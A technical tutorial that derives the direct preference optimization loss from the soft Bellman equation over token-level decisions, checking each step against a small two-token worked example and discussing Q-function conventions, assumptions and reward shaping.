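# Direct preference optimization as token-level Q-function learning: the soft Bellman derivation

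## Preference training and text generation as a sequence of decisions

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged better, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities agree with those judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method with a derivation that treats a whole response as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived the same training loss by treating each word or piece of a word as a separate choice. This second derivation interprets quantities inside the trained model that the first leaves uninterpreted. Understanding it requires some background in language modelling and in reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time.

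### Language models as policies

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the pick is a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a complete response y is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

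π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x,y₁) × π(y₃|x,y₁,y₂) × …

This is the chain rule of probability. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that any distribution over complete responses determines a unique set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa.

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. It switches the heater on below 70°F and otherwise leaves it off. A language model is also a policy, with a much larger set of situations.

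A model trained only on web text produces plausible continuations, which often aren't answers. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to assign higher probability to each token in example responses written by people or other models. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the model being trained should stay fairly close to.

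Example responses show the model what to write, and preference pairs add information about which alternatives are worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early recipe, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for comparisons, in which labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs of a chosen response, y_w (w for "win"), and a rejected one, y_l (l for "lose"). Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a usable theory of these choices has to allow for noise.

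### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual theory comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden score and that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. For language models the score is a reward r(x,y), and the model reads

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

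where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equivalently, a response's chance of winning is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the two exponentiated rewards. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 about 88%. In the InstructGPT recipe a separate network, the reward model, learns r by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected pairs, which amounts to finding the rewards that make the labelers' choices most probable.

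This assumption is strong because it puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a population that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. The InstructGPT team had to set the level by hand, shifting the reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average, whereas DPO makes use of the freedom to choose it.

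### The penalized objective and the 2023 derivation

With a reward in hand, one could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. That goes wrong in practice, since a learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that optimizing it without restraint makes the model's text less coherent. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference:

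maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors responses that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward. β is typically small. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models.

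If π may be any distribution over responses whatever, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for a single prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

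As a recipe for generating text the formula is hopeless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, that is around 10^470 terms. The 2023 paper avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for y_w and y_l. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* leaves the DPO loss:

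L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

Here the expectation is an average over the training pairs. Training does not require fitting a separate reward model or generating text from the model. The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] takes the place of the reward, which is why researchers call it the implicit reward.

A prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the reference gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. Then Z is 0.8 + 0.2e² ≈ 2.28, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.35 and B about 0.65. The implicit rewards are about −0.41 for A and 0.59 for B. Both are lower than the true rewards by β log Z ≈ 0.41, so the difference between them is still exactly 1, and preferences provide information only about this difference.

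(Readers who check these formulas against the 2024 paper will find a different version in its summary of the earlier work. That summary omits the 1/β in the exponent and has −Z(x) where β log Z(x) belongs. The loss it states is correct.)

### The token-level decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a problem with successive choices as a Markov decision process. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

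Lambert's thermostat and a language model both fit the definition:

| Element | Thermostat | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current room temperature | The prefix: the prompt plus all tokens so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token |
| Transition | The room warms or cools | The token joins the end of the prefix |
| Reward | 1 when within 2° of the target, otherwise 0 | A score for each token, often zero until the last |

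Here s is the prefix, a is the next token, and s' is the prefix with a appended. The starting state is the prompt. The Markov condition holds trivially because the prefix contains the entire history. Transitions are deterministic because a given prefix and token always produce the same next prefix, and the 2024 derivation relies on this determinism. When the model emits the end-of-sequence token, the process enters a terminal state, after which there is no further reward.

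Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so a reward counts the same at the three-hundredth token as at the third. The total reward could then be infinite if generation never ended, but responses do end. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explicitly assume this and note that in practice a cap on response length enforces it.

Rewards are now assigned to individual tokens, so the Bradley–Terry model compares responses by their total reward, the sum of r(s,a) over the tokens in each response. The probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of its total reward minus the other's. Assigning a single reward to the whole response is the special case in which the last token receives the entire reward and every other token receives zero.

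The penalty can also be written token by token. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses therefore equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) write the objective both ways in a single line in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. The goal and the best achievable policy are the same whether the actions are responses or tokens.

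### One choice or many

The InstructGPT recipe used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model generate responses, scores them, and then adjusts the probability of each token. PPO needs a training signal for every token, but the reward model scores only finished responses. In the usual setup, described by Shen and colleagues, each token receives its share of the KL penalty, −β log[π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], and the last token also receives the reward model's score. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of a prefix, which is the total reward still to come if the current policy continues from there. The Q-function gives the value of choosing a particular token at that prefix and following the policy afterwards. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix, and PPO makes tokens with positive estimated advantage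 more likely.

The InstructGPT paper nevertheless calls its setting a "bandit environment". A bandit is a decision problem with one choice per episode. Here, the model receives a prompt and produces a response, and the episode ends with a reward. Rafailov and colleagues call it "an interesting contradiction" that the reward treats the whole response as one action while the value function and the optimization work token by token.

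DPO has no such tension, because the 2023 derivation uses the bandit formulation throughout. With only one choice to make, the value of an action is its reward. But much of the value of a token in the middle of a response comes from the continuations it makes possible or rules out. The 2023 derivation therefore explains what the log ratio of a complete response means, but not what the log ratio of a single token means, even though the response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios.

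One can also resolve the mismatch by treating the whole response, rather than each token, as an action. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that if only complete responses earn true reward, the complete response is the natural action and estimating values for partial ones is unnecessary. They tested a method based on this view that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. It beat both PPO and DPO on all the datasets and models they tried, which is good evidence that training can do without a critic. It doesn't establish what the per-token log ratios of a DPO-trained model represent, and those ratios exist whether one treats tokens or whole responses as actions.

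Rafailov and colleagues instead derived DPO within the token-level process. They mainly use the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of a prefix to the values of the prefixes that can follow it. They claim that the DPO loss still follows when every token is a separate choice, and that β times a token's log ratio under the optimal policy is then its soft advantage. The soft advantage is how much choosing that token raises or lowers the expected reward, net of the KL penalty.

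## Deriving the DPO loss from the soft Bellman equation

The forward direction of the derivation computes the best policy from known rewards, working back from the last token to the prompt. Control researchers derived this direction more than a decade before DPO. The reverse direction solves for the rewards given the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by combining this reverse direction with the Bradley–Terry model.

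A small example is enough to check every step. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so there are four possible responses and no need for an end-of-sequence token. The reference policy gives each token a probability of 1/2 at every step, and β is 1. The reward for the first token is always 0. The reward for the second is ln 10 (about 2.30) if the response is AA or AB, ln 11 (about 2.40) if it is BA, and 0 if it is BB. These rewards are logarithms so that exponentiating them gives 10, 10, 11 and 1, which keeps the arithmetic in simple fractions.

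### Values, from the last token back

The soft value V*(s) of a prefix s is the highest score any policy can achieve from s onward. The score is the expected future reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over s and every later prefix. V* is zero once the response has ended, because no reward or KL penalty remains.

The soft Q-function scores a particular next token:

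Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s').

Q*(s, a) is the reward for token a plus the best score achievable from the prefix it leads to. It therefore includes the penalties for all the tokens after a but not the penalty for choosing a itself. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly. The penalty for the current choice enters through V*(s).

Suppose that Q*(s,a) is already known for every token a at some prefix s. What remains is a one-step problem: choose next-token probabilities p(a) to

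maximize  Σ_a p(a) Q*(s,a) − β Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/π_ref(a|s)].

This has the same form as the whole-response problem behind the 2023 derivation, with tokens in place of responses and Q* in place of the reward, so the same algebra solves it. Define

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β).

Solving the second line for Q* and substituting the result into the objective gives V*(s) − β KL(p ‖ π*), so π* is again the unique best choice. Its score is the log-sum-exp expression, which justifies calling that expression V*. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states this result for any set of outcomes and any signal on them. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) instead derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal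 Large Language Models*, define V* directly as the one-step maximum and use the same formulas for models whose prefix contains both an image and text.

It may not be obvious that solving each prefix separately produces the best policy for the whole response. It does, because the score from s splits into two parts: what happens at s, and the score from whichever prefix comes next. A higher score from s' can never lower the score from s. And if the policy may be anything at all, its probabilities at one prefix place no constraint on its probabilities at another. So one can begin at the final token, where Q* is just the reward, solve for the best probabilities there, use the resulting value as the payoff of the token before, and carry on to the prompt. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, write this out for an agent with two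 moves, an inner problem nested inside an outer one, and then repeat the step for any number of moves. (A real network shares its parameters across prefixes and cannot set each distribution independently. The derivation describes the ideal policy, which a network can only approximate.)

Substituting the formula for V* into the definition of Q* gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log Σ_a' π_ref(a'|s') exp(Q*(s',a')/β),

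where a' runs over the tokens that could follow a, and the second term is zero if a ends the response. If the next prefix were partly random, that term would become an average over the possible prefixes.

The sum in this equation covers only the vocabulary, but fully expanding it produces as many terms as Z(x), which sums over every possible response. This is because each Q* inside the sum depends on another sum one token later. DPO still needs a way to avoid computing values.

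### The example, solved forward

After a first token A, both endings have a reward of ln 10, so V*(A) = ln(½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = ln 10. After B, the endings have rewards of ln 11 and 0, so V*(B) = ln(½ × 11 + ½ × 1) = ln 6, about 1.79. The first token has no reward, so Q* at the prompt equals the value of the resulting prefix, which is ln 10 for A and ln 6 for B. The value of the prompt is then ln(½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = ln 8, about 2.08.

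| Prefix | Q* of token A | Q* of token B | V* | π* of A | π* of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | ln 10 | ln 6 | ln 8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Prompt, then A | ln 10 | ln 10 | ln 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prompt, then B | ln 11 | 0 | ln 6 | 11/12 | 1/12 |

BA has the highest reward, yet the optimal policy starts with A more often than with B. Starting with A guarantees a reward of 2.30. Starting with B leads to BA 11 times in 12, for an expected reward of about 2.20. Raising the probability of A as the second token from 1/2 to 11/12 also incurs a penalty of about 0.41, so the net value of starting with B is 1.79, or ln 6, as in the table.

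Over the whole response, the optimal policy earns an expected reward of about 2.26 and incurs a penalty of about 0.18, for a score of ln 8, or about 2.08. A policy that always produced BA would earn 2.40 but incur a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39, so it would score only 1.01. The unchanged reference policy would score 1.75. The optimum is therefore much closer to the reference policy than to always producing the single best response, at least when β = 1.

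### What kind of average a soft value is

V*(B) is 1.79, which lies between the reference policy's average reward after B (1.20) and the highest reward available there (2.40). A very small β barely penalizes departures from the reference policy, so the soft value approaches the highest reward. When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference, and the soft value approaches the reference policy's average.

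Unrolling the recursion all the way to the end of the response gives an explicit formula. In the case where all the reward arrives at the end, Zhang proves that

V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s],

where R is the final reward and the expectation covers completions of s sampled from the reference policy. At the prompt in the example, the four completions are equally likely and their exponentiated rewards average (10 + 10 + 11 + 1)/4 = 8, so the value is ln 8 again. If tokens along the way carry rewards too, R becomes the sum of all the rewards still to come.

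Replacing the soft Q-values with a more familiar kind of value would produce a different policy. One common way to grade the steps of a mathematical solution is to sample several completions from each partial solution and record the fraction that reach the right answer. Xiong and colleagues point out that this estimates Q-values without the regularization. The correct probability of the first token A is 0.625. Using the reference policy's average rewards as Q-values at the prompt would give 10/(10 + √11), about 0.75, and using the highest achievable rewards would give 10/21, about 0.48. Zhang warns against both substitutions in general, since an average under the reference policy leaves out later improvements to the policy and a maximum leaves out the penalty for making them.

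### Where the forward half comes from

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived this recursion in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* while working out how to predict a series of decisions from examples when new information keeps arriving. Of the many policies that match the averages in the examples, they chose the most uncertain (highest-entropy) one, conditioning each decision only on what the decision-maker could know at that moment. In the solution, as above, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value, and the value of a state is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values available there. They also noted that replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum turns their procedure into value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. Rafailov and colleagues cite the longer treatment in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive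 Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), whose applications include predicting taxi drivers' routes from more than 100,000 miles of driving data.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, turned the recursion into a method for training neural networks, called soft Q-learning. Their agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and they tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. They stressed that the agent must count the variety it can expect in later states as well as in the present one, which is why the future penalties belong inside Q*. Their setting allows an endless series of continuous actions, so they apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Text is easier because a response has a last token, so a single pass from the end to the beginning gives the exact values.

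Neither work needs a reference policy, because both reward entropy directly. When the reference is uniform over K tokens, as in the example, the KL divergence from it is log K minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. Zhang credits the equations for an arbitrary reference policy to 2019 work by Geist and colleagues.

### Solving for the reward

So far the rewards have been known and the policy unknown. Preference training has the opposite problem, with a policy that it can evaluate at every token and a reward that nobody has written down. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

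β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

and the right-hand side is, by definition, the soft advantage A*(s,a). Replacing Q* with r(s,a) + V*(s') gives the equation on which the rest of the derivation depends:

β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s).

The log ratio of a token is its reward plus the change in soft value that it causes. In the example, the first token never earns a reward, so its log ratio equals the change in soft value, which is ln 10 − ln 8 ≈ 0.22 for A and ln 6 − ln 8 ≈ −0.29 for B.

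A token can also earn a large reward and have a log ratio of zero. After a first A, either second token earns ln 10, nearly the largest reward in the example, but its log ratio is zero because V*(A) already includes the full ln 10. Interpreting the log ratio as a reward would wrongly suggest that the second token of AA is worthless, when it is worth exactly as much as the alternative.

We can check the log ratios at any prefix by averaging exp(log ratio/β), which equals π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), under the reference policy. The average must be 1, which Zhang derives from the fact that the policy's probabilities sum to one. At the prompt the two ratios are 5/4 and 3/4, and after B they are 11/6 and 1/6; both pairs average 1. So if one token's log ratio is positive, at least one other token's at the same prefix must be negative.

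### The telescoping sum

The equation for a single token still contains two soft values that nobody can compute for a real model. Adding it up over a whole response removes nearly all of them. Write s₀ for the prompt, s₁ for the prefix after one token, and so on up to s_N, the finished response. Then

β Σ log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]
= Σ r(s_t,a_t) + [V*(s₁) − V*(s₀)] + [V*(s₂) − V*(s₁)] + … + [V*(s_N) − V*(s_N−1)]
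= Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V*(s_N) − V*(s₀),

with t running from 0 to N − 1. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses like a folding telescope. V*(s_N) is zero because the response has ended. What remains is

total log ratio = total reward − V*(prompt).

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) compares this identity to the fundamental theorem of calculus, in which the small changes along a path add up to the difference between its ends. Before DPO, *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proved a version with entropy in place of the KL penalty. That version links the soft values at the start and end of any sequence of actions to the rewards and optimal log-probabilities in between.

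In the example, V*(prompt) is ln 8 and the identity holds for all four responses:

| Response | Reward | First token's log ratio | Second token's log ratio | Sum | Reward − ln 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ln 10 | ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 | 0 | ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 | ln(10/8) ≈ 0.22 |
| AB | ln 10 | ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 | 0 | ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 | ln(10/8) ≈ 0.22 |
| BA | ln 11 | ln(3/4) ≈ −0.29 | ln(11/6) ≈ 0.61 | ln(11/8) ≈ 0.32 | ln(11/8) ≈ 0.32 |
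| BB | 0 | ln(3/4) ≈ −0.29 | ln(1/6) ≈ −1.79 | ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08 | ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08 |

BA has the highest total even though its first token has a negative log ratio. The second token makes up for it.

The quantity β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the response's reward minus β log Z(x) in the 2023 derivation, and its total reward minus V*(prompt) in the token-level derivation. These are the same, because V*(prompt) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)] and the expectation is the sum that defines Z(x). The two derivations also give the same policy. In the example, multiplying the optimal token probabilities gives 10/32 for AA, 10/32 for AB, 11/32 for BA and 1/32 for BB. These equal the reference probabilities of 1/4 multiplied by the exponentiated rewards and divided by Z(x) = 8.

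The telescoped identity is more practical than the soft Bellman equation because it involves only the tokens in the response, whereas checking the Bellman equation at a prefix requires the Q-value of every possible next token. *Soft Policy Optimization* contrasts the two as "path consistency" and "Bellman consistency". Other possible tokens still affect the identity through the model's output probabilities, which the network already normalizes over the vocabulary at every step. A loss built on the identity can therefore work from two written responses without exploring others.

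### From the sum to the loss

Write S_π(y) for the total log ratio of a response y under a policy π, that is, β Σ log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]. The identity then says that the total reward of y is S_π*(y) + V*(prompt). The Bradley–Terry model needs the difference between the total rewards of two responses. If both answer the same prompt, V*(prompt) appears in each total and cancels, just as β log Z(x) did in 2023:

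P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( S_π*(y_w) − S_π*(y_l) ).

The responses may have different lengths; each sum simply runs over its own tokens.

The optimal policy π* is still unknown, so the last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in its place. This is legitimate because every policy that gives each token a positive probability is the optimal policy for some reward. One such reward is the policy's own log ratio. With that reward, the recursion gives a soft value of zero at every prefix, and the formula for the optimal policy returns π_θ. Other rewards have the same optimal policy, and how much freedom that leaves is a question of its own. For the loss it is enough that each setting of the network's parameters corresponds to at least one reward and hence to definite preference probabilities. Training can then look for the setting whose probabilities best match the labelers' choices:

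L(θ) = −E[ log σ( S_θ(y_w) − S_θ(y_l) ) ].

This is the DPO loss. The 2024 paper prints π* inside the loss where it should have π_θ. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss by minimizing the KL divergence between the preferences in the dataset and those the policy implies. This is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the labelers' choices, because the two objectives differ only by a constant.

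The derived loss is identical to the 2023 DPO loss, so the same program computes both. The token-level derivation adds an equation for each term in the sum.

In the example, the log ratios for BA and AA differ by ln(11/8) − ln(10/8) = ln 1.1, so the policy implies that labelers prefer BA with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. The rewards give the same probability, 11/(11 + 10). For BA against BB, both calculations give 11/12. At the start of training, when the model equals the reference policy, every log ratio is zero, the implied probability of every preference is one half, and the average loss is ln 2, about 0.693. At the optimum, the average loss falls to about 0.287 for BA against BB, but only to 0.692 for BA against AA. The average loss cannot reach zero on either pair because, under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers sometimes choose the worse response.

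The responses BA and BB both start with B, so the log ratio of that token appears in both sums and cancels. The loss on this pair therefore depends only on the probabilities of the tokens after B. Pairs like this one, however many there are, give no direct information about whether B is a good first token. Learning that requires comparing responses with different first tokens.

### Two conventions for Q*

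A reader who turns from these formulas to the 2024 paper will find a different Q*. The paper includes the reference policy in the definition:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s').

The reason lies in the KL penalty, which splits into two pieces. For next-token probabilities p,

−β KL(p ‖ π_ref) = β Σ_a p(a) log π_ref(a|s) + β × entropy of p.

The first term is an expected value, so we can treat β log π_ref(a|s) as an extra reward for choosing a. The second term is the entropy bonus from maximum-entropy control. The problem then has the form that Ziebart, Haarnoja and their colleagues solved, and their formulas apply unchanged. *Trust-PCL* (2017), a robotics method that penalizes departures from a previous policy, used the same conversion.

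| Quantity | Reference kept outside Q* | Reference folded into Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | r + V*(s') | r + β log π_ref + V*(s') |
| V* | β log Σ π_ref exp(Q*/β) | β log Σ exp(Q*/β) |
| π* | π_ref exp((Q* − V*)/β) | exp((Q* − V*)/β) |
| Q* − V* | β log(π*/π_ref) | β log π* |
| Q* of A and B at the example's prompt | ln 10 and ln 6 | ln 5 and ln 3 |

The two columns have the same soft value and optimal policy but different Q*, so Q* − V* has a different meaning in each. At the prompt, for example, each folded Q-value is lower by ln 2, but the soft value is still ln(5 + 3) = ln 8.

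Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference policy into Q*, define the advantage as Q* − V*, and then identify the advantage with β log(π*/π_ref). Under this definition of Q*, however, Q* − V* equals β log π*, with no reference term. The identification is correct when the reference policy is kept outside Q*, as in the proof about rewards and Q-functions in the paper's appendix. The choice of convention doesn't affect the loss, because the equation for the log ratio in terms of r and V* is the same either way, but it does matter when extracting a Q-value from a model.

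The paper's claim that a language model is secretly a Q-function also relies on the folded convention. A network gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. With the reference folded in, π* comes from Q*/β in the same way. So if the model samples without rescaling its logits, β times the logits matches the folded Q* up to a constant that may differ between prefixes. With the reference outside, we must also subtract β log π_ref to get Q*. The rest of this discussion keeps the reference outside, as Xiong and colleagues and Zhang do, so that the log ratio and the soft advantage are always the same thing.

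### What the derivation assumes

V*(prompt) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. On a second prompt where each of the four responses earns ln 2 more, the exponentiated rewards are 20, 20, 22 and 2, and the prompt's value is ln 16, but the optimal policy and all its log ratios are unchanged. If BA on the original prompt is compared with AA on the new one, the Bradley–Terry model gives BA a probability of 11/31, about 35%, of winning. The log ratios still give 52% because the extra ln 2 doesn't affect them.

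Both responses must also be complete, because otherwise the values of the unfinished prefixes remain in the sums. In the example, if only the first tokens were compared, the log ratios of A and B at the prompt would differ by ln(5/4) − ln(3/4) = ln(5/3), although neither token has earned any reward. This difference is V*(A) − V*(B), a difference in future value that the loss would treat as a difference in reward already received. A complete response includes the end-of-sequence token, and Nguyen and colleagues state the identity for the trajectory "including termination". A response can also end at a length limit. *Beyond Imitation* treats a response as finished when it reaches either the end-of-sequence token or the maximum length.

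Setting V* to zero at the end of a response is partly a convention, since any other constant would appear in both totals and cancel. But the derivation fails if the terminal value varies between responses and is not included in the total reward. Such a value would affect the optimal policy, and therefore the log ratios, but not the labelers' choices.

The derivation assumes that labelers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards, although labelers see only the two finished texts. If they responded to the average reward per token instead, we would have to divide each total by its number of tokens, N for one response and M for the other, and the value of the prompt would no longer cancel. The difference would contain the term V*(prompt) × (1/N − 1/M), which is zero only when the lengths match. If the whole reward arrives at the end, however, the sum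 is the score of the finished response, and the assumption is no stronger than the one behind the 2023 derivation.

The derivation also requires the reference policy to give a positive probability to every token it might have to score, since otherwise the log ratio is undefined. Zhang also assumes a finite vocabulary, bounded rewards and responses of bounded length, all of which practical systems satisfy. Discounting would break the derivation, because with γ below 1 the values would no longer cancel when the log ratios are added up. Multiplying the log ratio at position t by γ^t, as the corresponding formula in *Trust-PCL* does, would restore the cancellation but produce a different loss, with less weight on later tokens.

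Finally, the telescoping sum relies on deterministic transitions, which ensure that the soft value added in one token's equation is the same value subtracted in the next. This condition may not hold when a model converses with a person or uses an unpredictable tool.

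## What the log ratio fixes and what depends on the prefix

Rearranging the equation for a token's log ratio gives one formula for its Q-value and another for its reward:

Q*(s,a) = (log ratio of a) + V*(s)

r(s,a) = (log ratio of a) + V*(s) − V*(s')

The unknown term in the Q-value, V*(s), depends only on the prefix, not on the next token. The log ratios therefore determine exactly how much better one token is than another at the same prefix, but not how good either is. At the prompt of the two-token example, the log ratios of A and B differ by ln(5/3), about 0.51, and so do their Q-values, ln 10 and ln 6.

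The reward formula also contains the value of the next prefix, which depends on which token is chosen, so the log ratios don't even determine which of two tokens earns more reward. For example, A and B both earn zero reward as first tokens, although their log ratios differ.

### Potential-based shaping

The difference between a reward and a log ratio has a form that reinforcement learning researchers studied long before DPO. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a task learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. But if, for example, an agent earns a bonus for each step toward a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth.

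Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the optimal policy stays the same if we add Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s', where Φ, called a potential, is any function of the state. An agent that leaves a state and comes back gains nothing from the added terms. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

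Over a whole response these additions telescope, and the total reward changes by Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for every finished response, the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, so the Bradley–Terry preferences between them do not change. The 2024 paper's definition of equivalent rewards omits this condition, which is necessary because a potential of 5 on one finished response and 0 on the others would raise that response's total reward by 5 relative to the others.

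Ng and colleagues considered agents without a KL penalty, but working back from the last token gives the same result with one. Suppose shaping has lowered the soft value of the next prefix by Φ(s'). The new Q-value is then

r(s,a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s) + V*(s') − Φ(s') = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

Every Q-value at s falls by Φ(s), so the soft value of s also falls by Φ(s), and the same argument applies one token earlier. The soft advantage Q* − V* and the policy therefore don't change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove the corresponding result for ordinary values and advantages.

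If the potential is V*, the shaped reward is r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s), which is the log ratio. Shaping lowers the soft value of each prefix s by V*(s), so the soft value is zero at every prefix when the log ratio is the reward. An agent with this reward can choose each token by its immediate reward and penalty alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call such an agent "myopic".

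### Three rewards with the same optimal policy

In the two-token example, the original reward comes entirely at the second token. The table compares that reward with the log-ratio reward and with an "early" reward, obtained by setting Φ to ln 11 at the prefix B and to zero everywhere else.

| Token | Terminal-only reward | Log-ratio reward | Early reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 | 0 |
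| B first | 0 | ln(3/4) ≈ −0.29 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 |
| A after A | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| B after A | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| A after B | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 | ln(11/6) ≈ 0.61 | 0 |
| B after B | 0 | ln(1/6) ≈ −1.79 | −ln 11 ≈ −2.40 |
| Soft value of the prompt | ln 8 | 0 | ln 8 |

All three rewards have the same optimal policy. With the log-ratio reward, the soft value after each token is zero, so multiplying the reference probability of 1/2 by the exponentiated rewards gives the policy directly, with probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 at the prompt and 11/12 and 1/12 after B. With the early reward, the soft value after B is ln(½ × 1 + ½ × 1/11) = ln(6/11). Adding the immediate reward of ln 11 gives B a Q-value of ln 6 at the prompt, as before.

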